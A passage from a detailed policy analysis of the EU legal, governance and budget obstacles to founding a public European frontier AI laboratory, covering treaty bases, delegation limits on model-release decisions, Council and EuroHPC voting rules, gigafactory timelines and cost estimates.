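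The case was still pending in May 2026. Bonini's *Kubilius* (2026) reports that Andrius Kubilius, the defence commissioner, insisted then that Article 122 was the only appropriate basis and said that annulment would not automatically stop the scheme. The Union would aim to keep the regulation's effects until the Parliament and the Council replaced it. Lending has continued, and Euronews' *Brussels approves Hungary's €5.4bn defence loan* (2026) describes the 28 October approval as the end of SAFE's first round.

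A permanent AI laboratory would be harder to defend under Article 122 than SAFE is. Europe's lag in AI has developed over years, and a laboratory is a long-term change to the Union's research system. The article would fit much better if a foreign government suddenly cut off AI chips or access to leading models, because Europe would face a severe shortage of particular products. The Council could perhaps use it to buy computing time or lend money to affected states, but would still need another legal basis for an institution meant to outlast the crisis.

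If the Council wins, emergency loans would become a more tempting way to fund national AI spending. But a win for the Parliament would not hurt large industrial programmes, because the Parliament argues that Article 173 should have been the legal basis for a €150 billion scheme.

### Guarding the model and using it for defence

The more useful a model becomes to governments, the more it bears on national security, which Article 4(2) TEU leaves to the member states. The Court does not exempt a government from EU law merely because it invokes national security, but the Union cannot set up its own intelligence service to protect a laboratory. Under Article 346 TFEU, no member state has to supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

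The laboratory could still do a good deal to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by restricting access, keeping the weights on isolated machines and applying the EU's rules for classified information. But staff clearances depend on security checks by national authorities. If a spy tried to recruit an employee, the host country's agencies would investigate, and another member state that knew about the plan could decide how much to tell the laboratory. The founding act can require the host country to protect the site, but it cannot force all 27 member states to share their intelligence.

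Article 346 also lets a state take measures it considers necessary to protect essential security interests connected with the production of or trade in arms, provided the measures do not harm competition in products that are not specifically military. In a 2012 case about equipment for the Finnish armed forces (C-615/10), the Court held that a product with civilian uses falls under the exception only if its maker specially designed or substantially modified it for military purposes. A general-purpose model would not normally qualify just because an army wanted to buy it, but a version rebuilt to control weapons might.

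The research and industry articles may be enough for the Union to support the development and trials of a model for government use outside defence, such as helping a ministry analyse documents. Each national government would then decide whether to use it. For defence, the source of the money needs more care, because Horizon Europe's regulation requires most of the research it funds to focus exclusively on civil applications. A laboratory funded mainly by Horizon could not simply begin a military programme.

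The European Defence Fund shows that the Union may pay for military research and development when the founding act provides for it. Companies and research organisations usually develop the technology, and the member states buy and use it. The fund does not pay for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over attacks on people, except for certain defensive systems. Separately, Article 41(2) TEU keeps the cost of military operations out of the EU budget.

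EuroHPC has been moving towards security work. In its gigafactory proposal, the European Commission wanted to open EuroHPC's supercomputers to security applications as well as civilian ones. The proposal's preamble also listed defence among the sectors that need large amounts of computing power. The Council of the European Union's version omits that list but includes security uses among the needs that EuroHPC's technologies should meet. A research body can evidently do some security work without a separate defence article, though "security" is a vague word and the regulation does not make EuroHPC a military laboratory.

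A project with civilian and military branches would therefore do best to keep separate budgets and rules for them. The proposed Competitiveness Fund might make that easier by bringing digital and defence programmes into one fund, but it would not change who decides whether a national army may use the model.

### Who may decide to release a model

Even if the Union can lawfully found a laboratory, it can give that laboratory only limited powers. The Court set this limit in *Meroni* (case 9/56) in 1958. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private-law bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to keep the price of scrap metal stable. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill and won. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, whose use it must supervise, but not the wide discretion involved in making economic policy.

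The Court applied this doctrine less strictly in a 2014 case about short selling (C-270/12). Short sellers sell shares they do not own, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. A 2012 regulation allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to ban the practice in an emergency. The United Kingdom argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion.

The Court disagreed because the regulation strictly limited ESMA's power. ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or stability with cross-border effects, and only if national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies and review any ban at least every three months. The decision also required technical expertise, and courts could review it. An EU agency may therefore make difficult judgments that bind private parties if the law defines when and how it may do so.

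*Meroni* may not apply when a laboratory publishes an ordinary research model, because every research organisation decides what to publish and its decision imposes no duty on anyone else. Releasing a very capable model is different if the laboratory must weigh economic benefits for the whole Union against, say, a higher risk of cyberattacks. That begins to look like the kind of policy choice that the Court wants accountable institutions to make. A legal challenge would be even more likely to succeed if the laboratory could also forbid companies to release their own models.

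A founding regulation could reduce the problem by specifying which dangerous abilities the laboratory must test for, what results would rule out publication, and whose advice it must take. It could let the director release models below those thresholds and leave harder cases to the Commission. There is a precedent in banking law. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, draws up the plan for winding up a failing bank, but the plan takes effect only after the Commission endorses its discretionary parts or the Council has had a chance to object. In 2024 the Court relied on this arrangement, and on *Meroni*, when it held that the Commission's endorsement gave such a plan its legal force (C-551/22 P).

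Under the Centre for Future Generations' design, a board of national political representatives approves important releases. Its members would represent governments, but the board would not be the Council and could not claim the Council's powers under the treaties. Changing the design to give the Commission the final decision on the hardest cases would be legally safer, though the governments paying for the laboratory might dislike it.

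The short-selling judgment is also a better guide to withholding a model than to releasing one. A ban on short selling expires unless ESMA renews it, and a court can annul it. A laboratory could likewise reconsider every few months whether to keep withholding a model. But once it publishes the weights, people can copy them, and no court can recover every copy. The founding regulation should therefore set stricter conditions for publishing a powerful model than for keeping it private, and leave time for a legal challenge before the weights become public.

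## Who would decide, and how fast

If the Union founded its laboratory as a joint undertaking, the national governments would have most of the say. The Council adopts the founding regulation under Article 188 TFEU and only has to consult the Parliament. The article sets no special majority, so the usual qualified majority applies.

The process has to start with a proposal from the Commission. The Parliament and the Council can each ask for one, but the Commission may decline if it gives reasons. Under Article 293 TFEU, the Council can change a proposal against the Commission's wishes only if it is unanimous. If a majority of governments wanted a different site, for example, they would have to persuade either the Commission or every other government.

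The Parliament has more power over the money. It adopts the research framework programme and the annual budget jointly with the Council, within the ceilings of a seven-year budget that every government must approve. If it disliked the founding regulation, it could try to cut the laboratory's funds, but that would be a clumsy way to get a single clause changed, such as one on who may release a model.

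### What a qualified majority takes

A founding regulation would need votes from at least 55% of the 27 member states, which means 15 states. Those states must also represent at least 293.9 million of the EU's about 452.2 million inhabitants, based on the population figures that *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) sets for votes in 2026. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

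Opponents can therefore block a proposal in two ways. Thirteen states can do it whatever their size, because only 14 are then left. A smaller group can also do it if it has at least four members and more than 35% of the population, or about 158.3 million people. Germany and France together have 152.1 million, so they would need two partners with about six million people between them. Denmark and Malta would be just enough:

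83,502,300 + 68,635,943 + 5,985,790 + 574,250 = 158,698,283

If the Commission proposed turning EFAI into a joint undertaking with one central site and EFAI's seven founders voted in favour, they would represent 273.7 million people, or 60.5% of the Union's population. Spain's vote alone would be enough to meet the population requirement, but the plan would still need the support of seven more governments. The 13 smallest countries outside the founding group could together block it, although they have only about 12% of the population. A small country that expected no site, few contracts and little computing time would have no strong reason to vote for the plan, so the founders would probably have to offer some of these things to several small countries at once.

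### How long the gigafactory amendment took

The regulation that added gigafactories to EuroHPC's tasks is the best recent measure of how fast the Union can act. The Commission sent its proposal to the Council on 15 July 2025, and EuroHPC opened the call for bids 380 days later, on 30 July 2026.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Council negotiates its position | 15 July to 9 December 2025 | 147 |
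| Parliament completes its opinion | 9 to 17 December 2025 | 8 |
| Council adopts the regulation | 17 December 2025 to 16 January 2026 | 30 |
| Regulation takes effect | 16 to 20 January 2026 | 4 |
| EuroHPC and the governments prepare the call | 20 January to 30 July 2026 | 191 |

The amendment itself took six months, which is quick for the Union. EuroHPC's first founding regulation took about eight and a half months, and its second took ten. The amendment was easier to pass than a law creating a new laboratory would be, because it extended an existing body and the European Commission skipped the impact assessment. The Commission had also gathered ideas from possible bidders between April and June 2025 and discussed the plan with the states on EuroHPC's board. The Union opened the call almost 16 months after the Commission began gathering those ideas.

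Talks among the governments took up most of the legislative time. Their research officials met six times between July and November, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025). The Council's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) shows that Denmark, which chaired the talks, was on its fifth draft by 25 November. The Parliament added very little delay. The Council did not ask for the Parliament's opinion until 4 September, and the ministers spent nearly all of the next three and a half months on their own negotiations.

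The Council of the European Union then hurried because governments wanted to pay for gigafactories with leftover money from the Union's pandemic recovery fund, which they had to transfer by 31 August 2026. The Council had ministers vote in writing and made the regulation take effect the day after publication instead of after the usual 20 days, which brought the date forward from 9 February to 20 January. Nicodemos Damianou, a Cypriot deputy minister, called the adoption a "bold and swift step", CDO Magazine reported. But EuroHPC and the governments then spent more than six months preparing the call.

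On the day of the vote, ten governments, including those of France, Germany, Spain and Poland, had complained that they were supposed to make binding commitments within weeks but had not seen the draft call, the draft procurement agreement or the draft contract for hosting a site. The Council of the European Union attached their statement to the result. These ten states have 65.6% of the Union's population and could easily have blocked the regulation. They voted for it anyway, saying they did "not intend to hinder the adoption of the regulation", and asked for enough time to examine the contracts before the call.

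This probably explains much of the delay, because the regulation required the states to commit their money before EuroHPC could open the call. It also makes the unanimous vote weaker evidence of political agreement, since the governments had agreed that gigafactories should exist but had not settled the terms on which they would pay for them. A laboratory would need contracts that are harder to agree on, covering who owns the models and who may see the most dangerous ones. If ministers voted on the founding regulation before those contracts were ready, the law could again pass quickly and the project start late.

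### What the Parliament's opinion changed

The Council must wait for the Parliament's opinion because the Court of Justice treats consultation as an essential part of the procedure. In 1980 the Court annulled a regulation on isoglucose, a sweetener, because the Council had adopted it without that opinion (*Roquette Frères*, case 138/79). The Parliament's opinion can influence the Council, but the treaty does not require the Council to follow it.

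The Court has since ruled that the Council may settle a common approach before the Parliament's opinion arrives, as long as it leaves the final decision until afterwards (C-417/93). The Council must consult again if the final text differs in essence from the one the Parliament examined, unless the changes are broadly those the Parliament wanted. The Parliament may not hold up an urgent act by refusing to cooperate. In 1995 it lost a case over trade preferences for developing countries (C-65/93) because it had postponed its vote even though it knew the Council needed the opinion by the end of the year.

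The ministers agreed on their text in December 2025, eight days before the Parliament voted. The Parliament approved the gigafactory proposal by 604 votes to 37, with 18 abstentions, but added a long list of amendments. It also asked the Council of the European Union, in *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025), to notify it of any departure from its version. The table compares the Parliament's version with the regulation the Council adopted a month later.

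| Subject | Parliament's version | Adopted regulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of a gigafactory | More than 100,000 advanced AI processors | "Sufficient capacity" for very large models, with no number |
| Location | Geographical balance counts in the selection | No such criterion |
| Jobs | Separate criterion for skilled jobs and talent | Only the effect on Europe's "talent pool", as part of another criterion |
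| Consortium members from non-participating countries | Barred, with exceptions case by case | Restricted or excluded if they threaten the Union's interests |
| Reporting | Annual figures on large European models developed and computing used for them | Annual audit and data on use of the Union's computing time |
| States' votes on gigafactories | In proportion to their contributions | By number of states and population for most decisions |

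A comparison of the Council's text before and after the opinion shows that, apart from legal and linguistic tidying, the ministers changed only the date on which the regulation took effect, and they did that because of the recovery money. The Parliament may have had some influence earlier, since its industry committee voted on 20 November, a week before the officials' last meeting. But its main requests appear in neither version.

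Events followed the same order in 2021, when the Council was replacing EuroHPC's first regulation. The ministers agreed on their approach on 28 May, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation on establishing the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (HPC)* (2021), and the Parliament gave its opinion on 24 June. It voted 643 to 9 in favour, with amendments, according to Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work. Even a very large majority evidently gives the Parliament little power over a joint undertaking.

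It is harder to say whether this made the gigafactories worse. The Parliament's minimum size would have ruled out the four medium sites in the current call, which need only 75,000 chips even after expansion. That minimum would have concentrated the computing power, but the Parliament also wanted geographical balance, which would have spread it out. The reporting rule was a better idea, because annual figures on the large models trained at each site would show whether the programme was producing any European models, and they would have cost very little to collect.

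The Parliament's weak position would matter more with a laboratory, because the laboratory's board might one day decide whether to release a dangerous model. The Council could choose to write the Parliament's main demands into the founding regulation. Adding the article on industry as a second legal basis would give the Parliament an equal say, but it and the Council would then have to agree on a common text, which often takes more than a year.

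### Inside EuroHPC's governing board

Once a joint undertaking exists, its governing board takes most of the important decisions. EuroHPC's board has one representative from the Commission and one from each participating state. Under the founding regulation published on EUR-Lex, the representatives must try to reach consensus and vote only if that fails. The Commission then casts half the votes as a single block on the Union's behalf. The states share the other half, and how those votes are divided depends on the decision.

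For general administration, such as appointing the executive director, each participating state has an equal vote, so Iceland's vote counts as much as Germany's. A decision needs the Commission's vote and at least half of the states' votes. The board counts absent members in the total, so staying away has the same effect as voting no.

The board uses nearly the same rule as the Council to choose a supercomputer site or select gigafactory bids. The Commission must agree, along with 55% of the member states in EuroHPC, representing 65% of their combined population. Research grants need two votes. First, the Commission and 55% of all participating states must approve the plan, with each state having an equal vote. The member states then vote under the population rule. If a frontier laboratory copied these statutes, a new line of research would probably have to pass both votes.

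For some decisions about a particular machine or gigafactory, the states vote in proportion to what they have paid. The board then needs 75% of all votes, which sounds like a very high bar. But the Commission already has 50%, so it needs only another 25%, or half of the votes that belong to the states:

50% + (½ × 50%) = 75%

A government that provides half of the national money for a gigafactory can therefore decide such matters with the Commission, even if every other paying state objects. A government that provides more than half can also block decisions, but it still needs the Commission's agreement to make them.

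The executive director runs EuroHPC from day to day, manages the staff, drafts the budget and the work programme, and signs contracts. The director must stay within what the board has approved, and the board keeps many practical decisions about gigafactories for itself. It must approve the launch of each call, the winning consortia, and any framework contract (a standing agreement with a supplier) that EuroHPC sets up for essential parts such as AI processors. This is reasonable for a body that buys a few very expensive machines, but a laboratory director who needed board approval to arrange a supply of chips would be at a serious disadvantage against a company.

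The Centre for Future Generations' design avoids some of this by keeping its political board out of daily management. The founding regulation would have to spell out that separation in detail. It could give the director a multi-year budget and the right to move people and computing power between projects. The board would keep the decisions that governments have good reason to control, such as admitting a new country or releasing a model above a set level of risk.

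### The pressure to spread sites

The adopted regulation does not require a gigafactory in each region, and the ministers left out the Parliament's criterion of geographical balance. The funding rules still favour spreading the sites out, since each government pays for a site on its own territory.

The Council of the European Union also made it easier to divide a single gigafactory, which it lists among its main changes to the Commission's proposal. A gigafactory may now have several locations, even in different countries, if one of them is large enough to count as a gigafactory on its own. A single consortium must run all the locations as one system, with very fast connections between them. If the locations are in several countries, the Union may support one site of the required size in each.

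Governments can also ask EuroHPC to connect their national computing centres to its network. A centre that performs at least as well as any of EuroHPC's existing supercomputers receives an official seal, and the country may then offer other Europeans time on it. This is a cheap way to include countries that did not win a site. It may help researchers who need modest amounts of computing, but it does not help a team that needs 100,000 chips in one place.

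The European Space Agency, which is separate from the Union, also spreads its contracts among member countries, roughly in proportion to what each country pays. This rule keeps governments willing to contribute, but it means the agency cannot always choose the best or cheapest supplier. An AI laboratory could apply the rule to buildings or small research grants with little harm. Applying it to the team that trains the main model would split up the people who most need to work together.

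### Protection from capture and the cost of sharing control

Supporters of shared control argue that it would stop one government from taking over a powerful laboratory, and the voting rules support their argument. Germany, with 18.5% of the Union's population, cannot block a regulation in the Council by itself. Decisions by EuroHPC's board need support from both the Commission and the states. A government that feels outvoted can leave with six months' notice, though it must still pay for what the board approved before then.

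These rules have not been seriously tested. No gigafactory exists yet, and governments have less reason to seek control of a supercomputer than of a frontier model. A host government could also gain influence without any votes, for example through its control of the site's electricity supply or through its police and intelligence services. But any government that tried to direct the laboratory openly would need the support of the Commission and many other states. This would give the rest of Europe a much stronger safeguard than a national laboratory would.

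Critics reply that the same rules make it too hard to concentrate money and people, because every state whose vote is needed can ask for something in return. The scattered sites of the gigafactory programme are consistent with that argument. But CERN also shares control among many governments, and it has kept its main accelerators on one site for 70 years. Its members all need the same machine and pay into a common budget, while EuroHPC's members pay mostly for machines in their own countries. This difference in funding probably does more to scatter the gigafactory sites than the voting rules do.

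If that is right, a laboratory could have both shared control and a single main site, provided that most of the money came from a common budget and the governments chose the site at the start. That choice might be very difficult. In 2017, when the European Medicines Agency had to leave London because of Brexit, Amsterdam and Milan were tied after three rounds of voting, and ministers chose Amsterdam by drawing lots. Even drawing lots between two good sites would be better than building half the laboratory in each.

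### Keeping up with frontier models

The leading companies move much faster than the gigafactory programme has so far. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, and reported that the best models scored under 1%. In November it confirmed a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with a test setup adapted to the company's models. An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, had been in use only two months before. Between March and November, the Union finished preparing its call for gigafactories, opened it and extended the deadline.

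This comparison is somewhat unfair, since the Union would have to found a laboratory only once, and companies also need a year or more to build a large data centre. Taking ten months to found the laboratory would be tolerable if it could then work quickly. The greater danger is that its later decisions would also need the governments' approval and be as slow as the founding. EuroHPC's board plans its spending in annual work programmes. If a laboratory decided in January which methods to fund, a competitor could make them obsolete by the autumn, and the director would need the power to drop them without waiting for the next programme.

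## Whether the money can be raised

Even a director free to change plans would depend on money that governments had agreed to years earlier. The Union has no income tax of its own, and it may not normally run a deficit as national governments do. Three articles of the TFEU control what it can spend, and two of them give every member state a veto. A single government could therefore hold up new money for the laboratory, even though a qualified majority could found it.

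### The budget rules

Article 310 requires the Union's revenue and spending to balance. It also forbids the institutions to adopt an act with appreciable costs unless the Union can pay for it from its own income and within its long-term spending plan. The Council therefore could not found a €30 billion laboratory without first establishing that the Union could pay for it.

The EU's regular income, known in EU law as its "own resources", consists of customs duties, a share of value-added tax, a charge on unrecycled plastic packaging waste and, above all, a payment from each member state in proportion to its gross national income (GNI). Under Article 311, the Council must decide unanimously what these resources are and how much they may raise. Every member state must then approve the decision under its own constitution, usually by a vote in parliament.

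Article 312 governs the multiannual financial framework, the seven-year plan that caps the annual budgets. The Council adopts the framework unanimously, after a majority of all members of the European Parliament have consented. The European Council could agree unanimously to let the Council use a qualified majority instead, but it has never done so.

If the institutions do not adopt a new framework before the current one expires at the end of 2027, the 2027 spending caps stay in force. That would keep the Union running but would do little to fund a new laboratory, because those caps leave no room for a project of this size. Horizon Europe also ends in 2027, so the Parliament and the Council would have to pass a new research programme as well.

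A government is unlikely to veto a budget of nearly €2 trillion over one laboratory. The veto matters more in the bargaining over the budget's total size, where each government defends the programmes that pay its own farmers, regions or researchers, and a laboratory that does not yet exist has few defenders.

### What the pandemic recovery fund established

Supporters of joint borrowing point to NextGenerationEU, the Union's pandemic recovery fund. In December 2020 the Council authorised the Commission to borrow up to €750 billion (in 2018 prices) on the financial markets. Of this, €360 billion was for loans to member states and €390 billion for grants and other spending. All 27 states had approved the decision by the end of May 2021.

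The Covid-19 recovery fund showed that the Union can borrow on a very large scale and give the money away. The institutions reconciled this with the balanced-budget rule by assigning the borrowed money to a specific purpose outside the ordinary budget. But the Council decision that authorised the borrowing generally bars the Union from borrowing to pay for its operations. It allows the fund as an exception to address the consequences of Covid-19 and requires the Union to repay the debt by the end of 2058. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a challenge in 2022, partly because the decision limited the borrowing in amount, duration and purpose.

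Borrowing for an AI laboratory would therefore need another unanimous decision and another 27 national approvals, and governments would need a convincing reason to make a second exception. They agreed to the first within months, when their economies were shrinking. Falling behind in AI is a slower problem, and governments disagree about how serious it is.

Repaying the old debt also leaves less money for new projects. Lusa (2026), the Portuguese news agency, reported that a June draft of the 2028–2034 budget came to €1.94 trillion, or 1.23% of the Union's GNI, and to 1.13% without the repayment of the recovery fund. The difference is roughly €160 billion over seven years, or more than €22 billion a year, which is about twice what the proposed laboratory would cost.

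The Union can borrow more easily when someone else will repay the money, as member states must with SAFE's defence loans. Governments could use similar loans to pay their shares of a laboratory, but this would add to their national debts.

The European Investment Bank (EIB), which belongs to the member states, already raises most of the money it lends by selling bonds. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026) reports that the bank plans €70 billion of financing for innovation between 2025 and 2027 through its TechEU programme, with AI among the priorities. Most of this consists of loans, guarantees and investments that the bank expects to recover. A computing centre with paying customers could use such finance, but a laboratory that spends most of its money on research and publishes the results could not easily repay a loan.

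### What the laboratory would cost

The Centre for Future Generations bases its estimate of €30 billion to €35 billion on a fairly simple calculation, in which Juijn and colleagues arrive at €31.5 billion for the first three years.

| Item | Cost | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 GB200 superchips | €13 billion | €65,000 each |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | Extra 28% within server racks and 15% between them |
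| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and governance |

Most of the sums hold up. The exception is energy, where the stated assumptions (chips running at 80% of capacity, plus a quarter more power for cooling and other overheads) give only about €0.9 billion:

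470 MW × 80% × 1.25 × 26,280 hours × €0.07 per kWh ≈ €0.86 billion

The higher figure in the table may be prudent, because a Commission report from June 2026 found that electricity in the Union can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China, according to ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). Even at double the assumed price, the laboratory would pay about €1.7 billion for energy over three years. Expensive electricity is a handicap for European data centres, but the price of chips matters far more for this project.

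The estimate averages €10.5 billion a year, but the laboratory would need most of the money early. It would have to order €24.5 billion of equipment and buildings near the start, then spend about €2.3 billion a year on staff, energy and operations. If the Union paid in equal yearly instalments, the laboratory could not finish buying its hardware until the end of the third year, when the first chips would already be old. EU budget rules allow the Union to commit a large sum in one year and pay it out over several, but the governments would have to commit most of the money at once, before the laboratory had produced anything.

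Horizon Europe has about €93 billion for seven years, or €13.3 billion a year. The laboratory would take 79% of the annual amount, leaving little for the thousands of research projects the programme now supports. The whole EU budget could absorb the cost more easily. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU annual budget* reported that the Council's negotiating position for 2026 was €186.24 billion, and the laboratory would take 5.6% of a budget that size. But much of that money already goes to farm payments and regional funds.

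A leading AI company spends far more than the laboratory would. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for that quarter, which implies operating costs of about $17.6 billion. At the exchange rate ABC News used in July, the laboratory's three-year budget would cover those costs for about six months. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since Anthropic spends part of its money on serving customers, and a research laboratory would have far fewer of them. It still suggests that the amount estimated in 2024 would no longer be enough to put the laboratory among the leaders.

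Juijn and colleagues surveyed other proposals, which ranged from €25 billion to €110 billion, so theirs was near the low end even then. They defended the amount by comparing it with the European Chips Act. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Chips Act's headline figure of €43 billion combined national, private and EU money, and only about €3.3 billion was to come from the EU budget.

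### What the €30 billion for gigafactories consists of

The gigafactory programme has nearly the same headline cost as the proposed laboratory, but the Union has not yet raised the full amount. The Union and the member states are together to provide €10 billion of the €30 billion, and the Commission hopes that private investors will add the other €20 billion.

The public total fits the 17% limit on the Union's share, which the states must at least match. If the Union and the states each paid 17% of €30 billion, they would contribute €10.2 billion together. Assuming an even split, the money falls into four parts.

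| Part | Approximate amount | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU money for the opening phase | €1 billion | Committed |
| Remaining EU share | €4 billion | Depends on the 2028–2034 budget |
| Member states' share | €5 billion | Depends on national budgets and on which sites win |
| Private investment | €20 billion | Depends on the winning consortia |

When the call opened, Stan pointed out the gap between the €30 billion and the €1 billion. The gap is less alarming for the opening phase than for the whole programme. At the maximum rate of 17%, €1 billion can support about €5.9 billion of equipment. The seven sites must open with the equivalent of at least 220,000 H100 chips in total, so that would allow nearly €27,000 per chip, which is a realistic price. The Union can probably pay its share of the opening phase, but it has not yet secured the money for the expansion.

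InvestAI's €20 billion for gigafactories still had no settled legal or financial structure in June 2026, according to Warso and Keseru. The Commission, the EIB and the EIB's investment fund had signed a memorandum about financing gigafactories in December 2025 without stating how much any of them would pay. EuroHPC's legal ceiling of about €4.12 billion is much firmer, but it covers everything EuroHPC does, including its supercomputers and AI factories.

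Warso and Keseru recommend separating legal budget ceilings, guarantees, fundraising targets and private pledges, which EU announcements often add together. InvestAI's €200 billion, for example, combined €150 billion pledged by companies and investors with €50 billion of public money. A spokesperson for DigitalEurope, an industry association, complained that none of the public money was "fresh" (Science|Business, *EU to invest €50B to ‘supercharge’ innovation in artificial intelligence*, 2025). The Commission confirmed that the first EU contributions would come from existing programmes.

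Nobody can easily check how much the Union spends on AI. In 2024 the Court of Auditors recommended that the Commission label AI spending consistently across the whole EU budget. The Commission refused, citing the cost and the burden, and the Council agreed. If the Union wants to spend tens of billions on AI, it ought to know what it already spends, even though labelling every grant that involves some AI would be tedious.

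### The 2028–2034 budget

Any large EU contribution to a laboratory would have to come from the next long-term budget. The Commission proposed nearly €2 trillion in July 2025. Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, cut this by about 2% in June. António Costa, the president of the European Council, cut much more in his own compromise, which he presented on 21 November according to the European Council's *Multiannual Financial Framework* (2026).

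| Version | Whole budget, current prices | Horizon Europe, current prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission, July 2025 | Nearly €2 trillion | €175 billion |
| Cypriot presidency, June 2026 | €1.94 trillion | €167.9 billion |
| Costa, November 2026 | About €1.8 trillion | 57% more than now |

ERA Portal Austria's *Presidency presents MFF negotiating box* (2026) gives the first two research figures. The figure for Costa's increase comes from The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026). A 57% rise on €93 billion would bring Horizon Europe to about €146 billion, or more if the percentage already allows for inflation.

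Research funding would therefore rise substantially even under the smallest of the three budgets. One three-year round of funding for the laboratory would take €31.5 billion of the extra €53 billion. If the laboratory kept spending at that rate for all seven years, it would need about €74 billion, more than the whole increase. Other fields would then get less than they do under the present programme, and their researchers would have good reason to object.

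The European Competitiveness Fund might share the cost. In 2025 the Commission proposed about €234 billion for it, in addition to Horizon Europe's €175 billion. A little over €50 billion of the fund was for digital technology, or about €7 billion a year for AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and other digital projects together. The laboratory alone would cost more than that. The fund could certainly pay for the expansion of the gigafactories, and it could give a laboratory several billion euros a year if the Union dropped other digital plans.

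The next Horizon Europe would also have some room for large projects. The Commission's proposal listed next-generation AI as a possible "moonshot", alongside others such as CERN's planned successor to the Large Hadron Collider. So the Commission has considered AI as a single big project, but the other moonshots would compete for the same money.

According to the Council of the EU's *Multiannual Financial Framework (MFF) 2028-2034* (2026), the June draft would let the institutions raise or lower a programme's total by up to 20% over seven years, though the governments had not agreed on the percentage. For Horizon Europe, 20% would be about €34 billion, enough to fund the laboratory's first three years. But the overall caps would still apply, so any increase would usually require equal cuts to other programmes. The draft also set aside €2 billion a year for unforeseen needs, less than a fifth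 of the laboratory's annual cost.

The same draft gave €705 billion, or about 41% of the budget, to plans that each member state would draw up for its own regions, farmers and borders. A government would find it hard to give up money reserved for its own country in exchange for an uncertain share in a laboratory abroad.

### Where the talks stand

EU leaders discussed Costa's proposal on 26 November but did not agree, as Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reported. They will resume budget negotiations on 17 and 18 December, according to Europa Press' *Los líderes de la UE retomarán en diciembre la negociación del presupuesto* (2026).

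Costa's proposal would more than double spending on competitiveness and more than triple spending on defence. To make this acceptable, it would raise average national contributions only from 0.80% to 0.82% of GNI. Costa wants five new sources of income to cover more of the cost, including a levy on large companies' digital services and part of the money from carbon pricing. Article 311 requires a unanimous decision and national approvals for each.

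The Parliament's negotiators rejected the proposed budget as too small. The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan* (2026) reports that the negotiators put the total at 0.97% of GNI, excluding recovery fund costs, against 1.11% for the budget agreed in 2020. Siegfried Mureșan, one of the negotiators, said the proposal would not pay for new priorities such as competitiveness, defence and innovation without hurting regional and farm policy. The Parliament can refuse consent to the framework but cannot amend it.

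The leaders are struggling to agree on a rise in national contributions that would pay for less than half the laboratory, and they want to spend that money on other things. Lusa's figures imply that the Union's GNI will average about €22.5 trillion a year in 2028–2034. Costa's increase is 0.02% of that, or about €4.5 billion a year, while the laboratory would cost less than 0.05%.

The money may also arrive too late. On 30 November, the EU's envoy for industrial AI gave Europe 12 to 18 months, a deadline that falls between late November 2027 and the end of May 2028. Money from the next EU budget will be available in January 2028 at the earliest. Even after a budget deal in December 2026, negotiators would still have to agree on the detailed laws for each programme, so the laboratory could receive its first large payment just as the envoy's deadline passed.

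### The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund

The Commission wants to add a fund that would buy large stakes in European technology companies. Its proposed law on quantum technology, published on 25 November 2026, refers to equity financing under a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund (STEF). *European Commission Proposes a €50 Billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, puts the fund's envisaged size at €50 billion. The money would come from the Union, the member states and the EIB, and is meant to attract private investors too.

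The fund is still a plan at an early stage, although some headlines announced it as if it already existed. The fund's size depends on the budget that leaders failed to agree on the next day. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, called €50 billion a "starting point".

STEF would fill a gap. The European Innovation Council can invest up to €30 million in a company, and the planned Scaleup Europe Fund up to €300 million. Even the larger sum is about 1% of what Juijn and colleagues think a frontier developer needs. STEF is meant to make bigger, riskier and longer investments (The News International, *EU plans €50 billion tech fund to reduce US, China dependence*, 2026). The same article reports that the Union attracts only about 5% of the world's venture capital. The Commission also hopes that public stakes will keep the companies in Europe (Kitson, *EU plans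 to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies*, 2026).

None of this would directly pay for a public laboratory, since a joint undertaking or a non-profit has no shares to sell. The fund fits the view that the Union should leave model-building to companies. A large stake in a developer such as Mistral might produce a European frontier model sooner than a new institution would. It would also use public money to back one company against its European rivals, and each large investment in quantum computing would leave less of the fund for AI.

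### The larger targets

Von der Leyen told EU leaders in Dublin in November that Europe needs at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026). The gigafactories and STEF together come to €80 billion, or 16% of that, and most of the €80 billion is not yet secure. Technological sovereignty covers much more than AI, and the €500 billion is an estimate of what governments, companies and investors should spend together. It is best read as a measure of ambition, and no EU institution has the power to raise that much.

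The envoy's blueprint sets a more precise goal of raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). Euronews reports that the blueprint also calls for more investment, simpler rules and faster certification.

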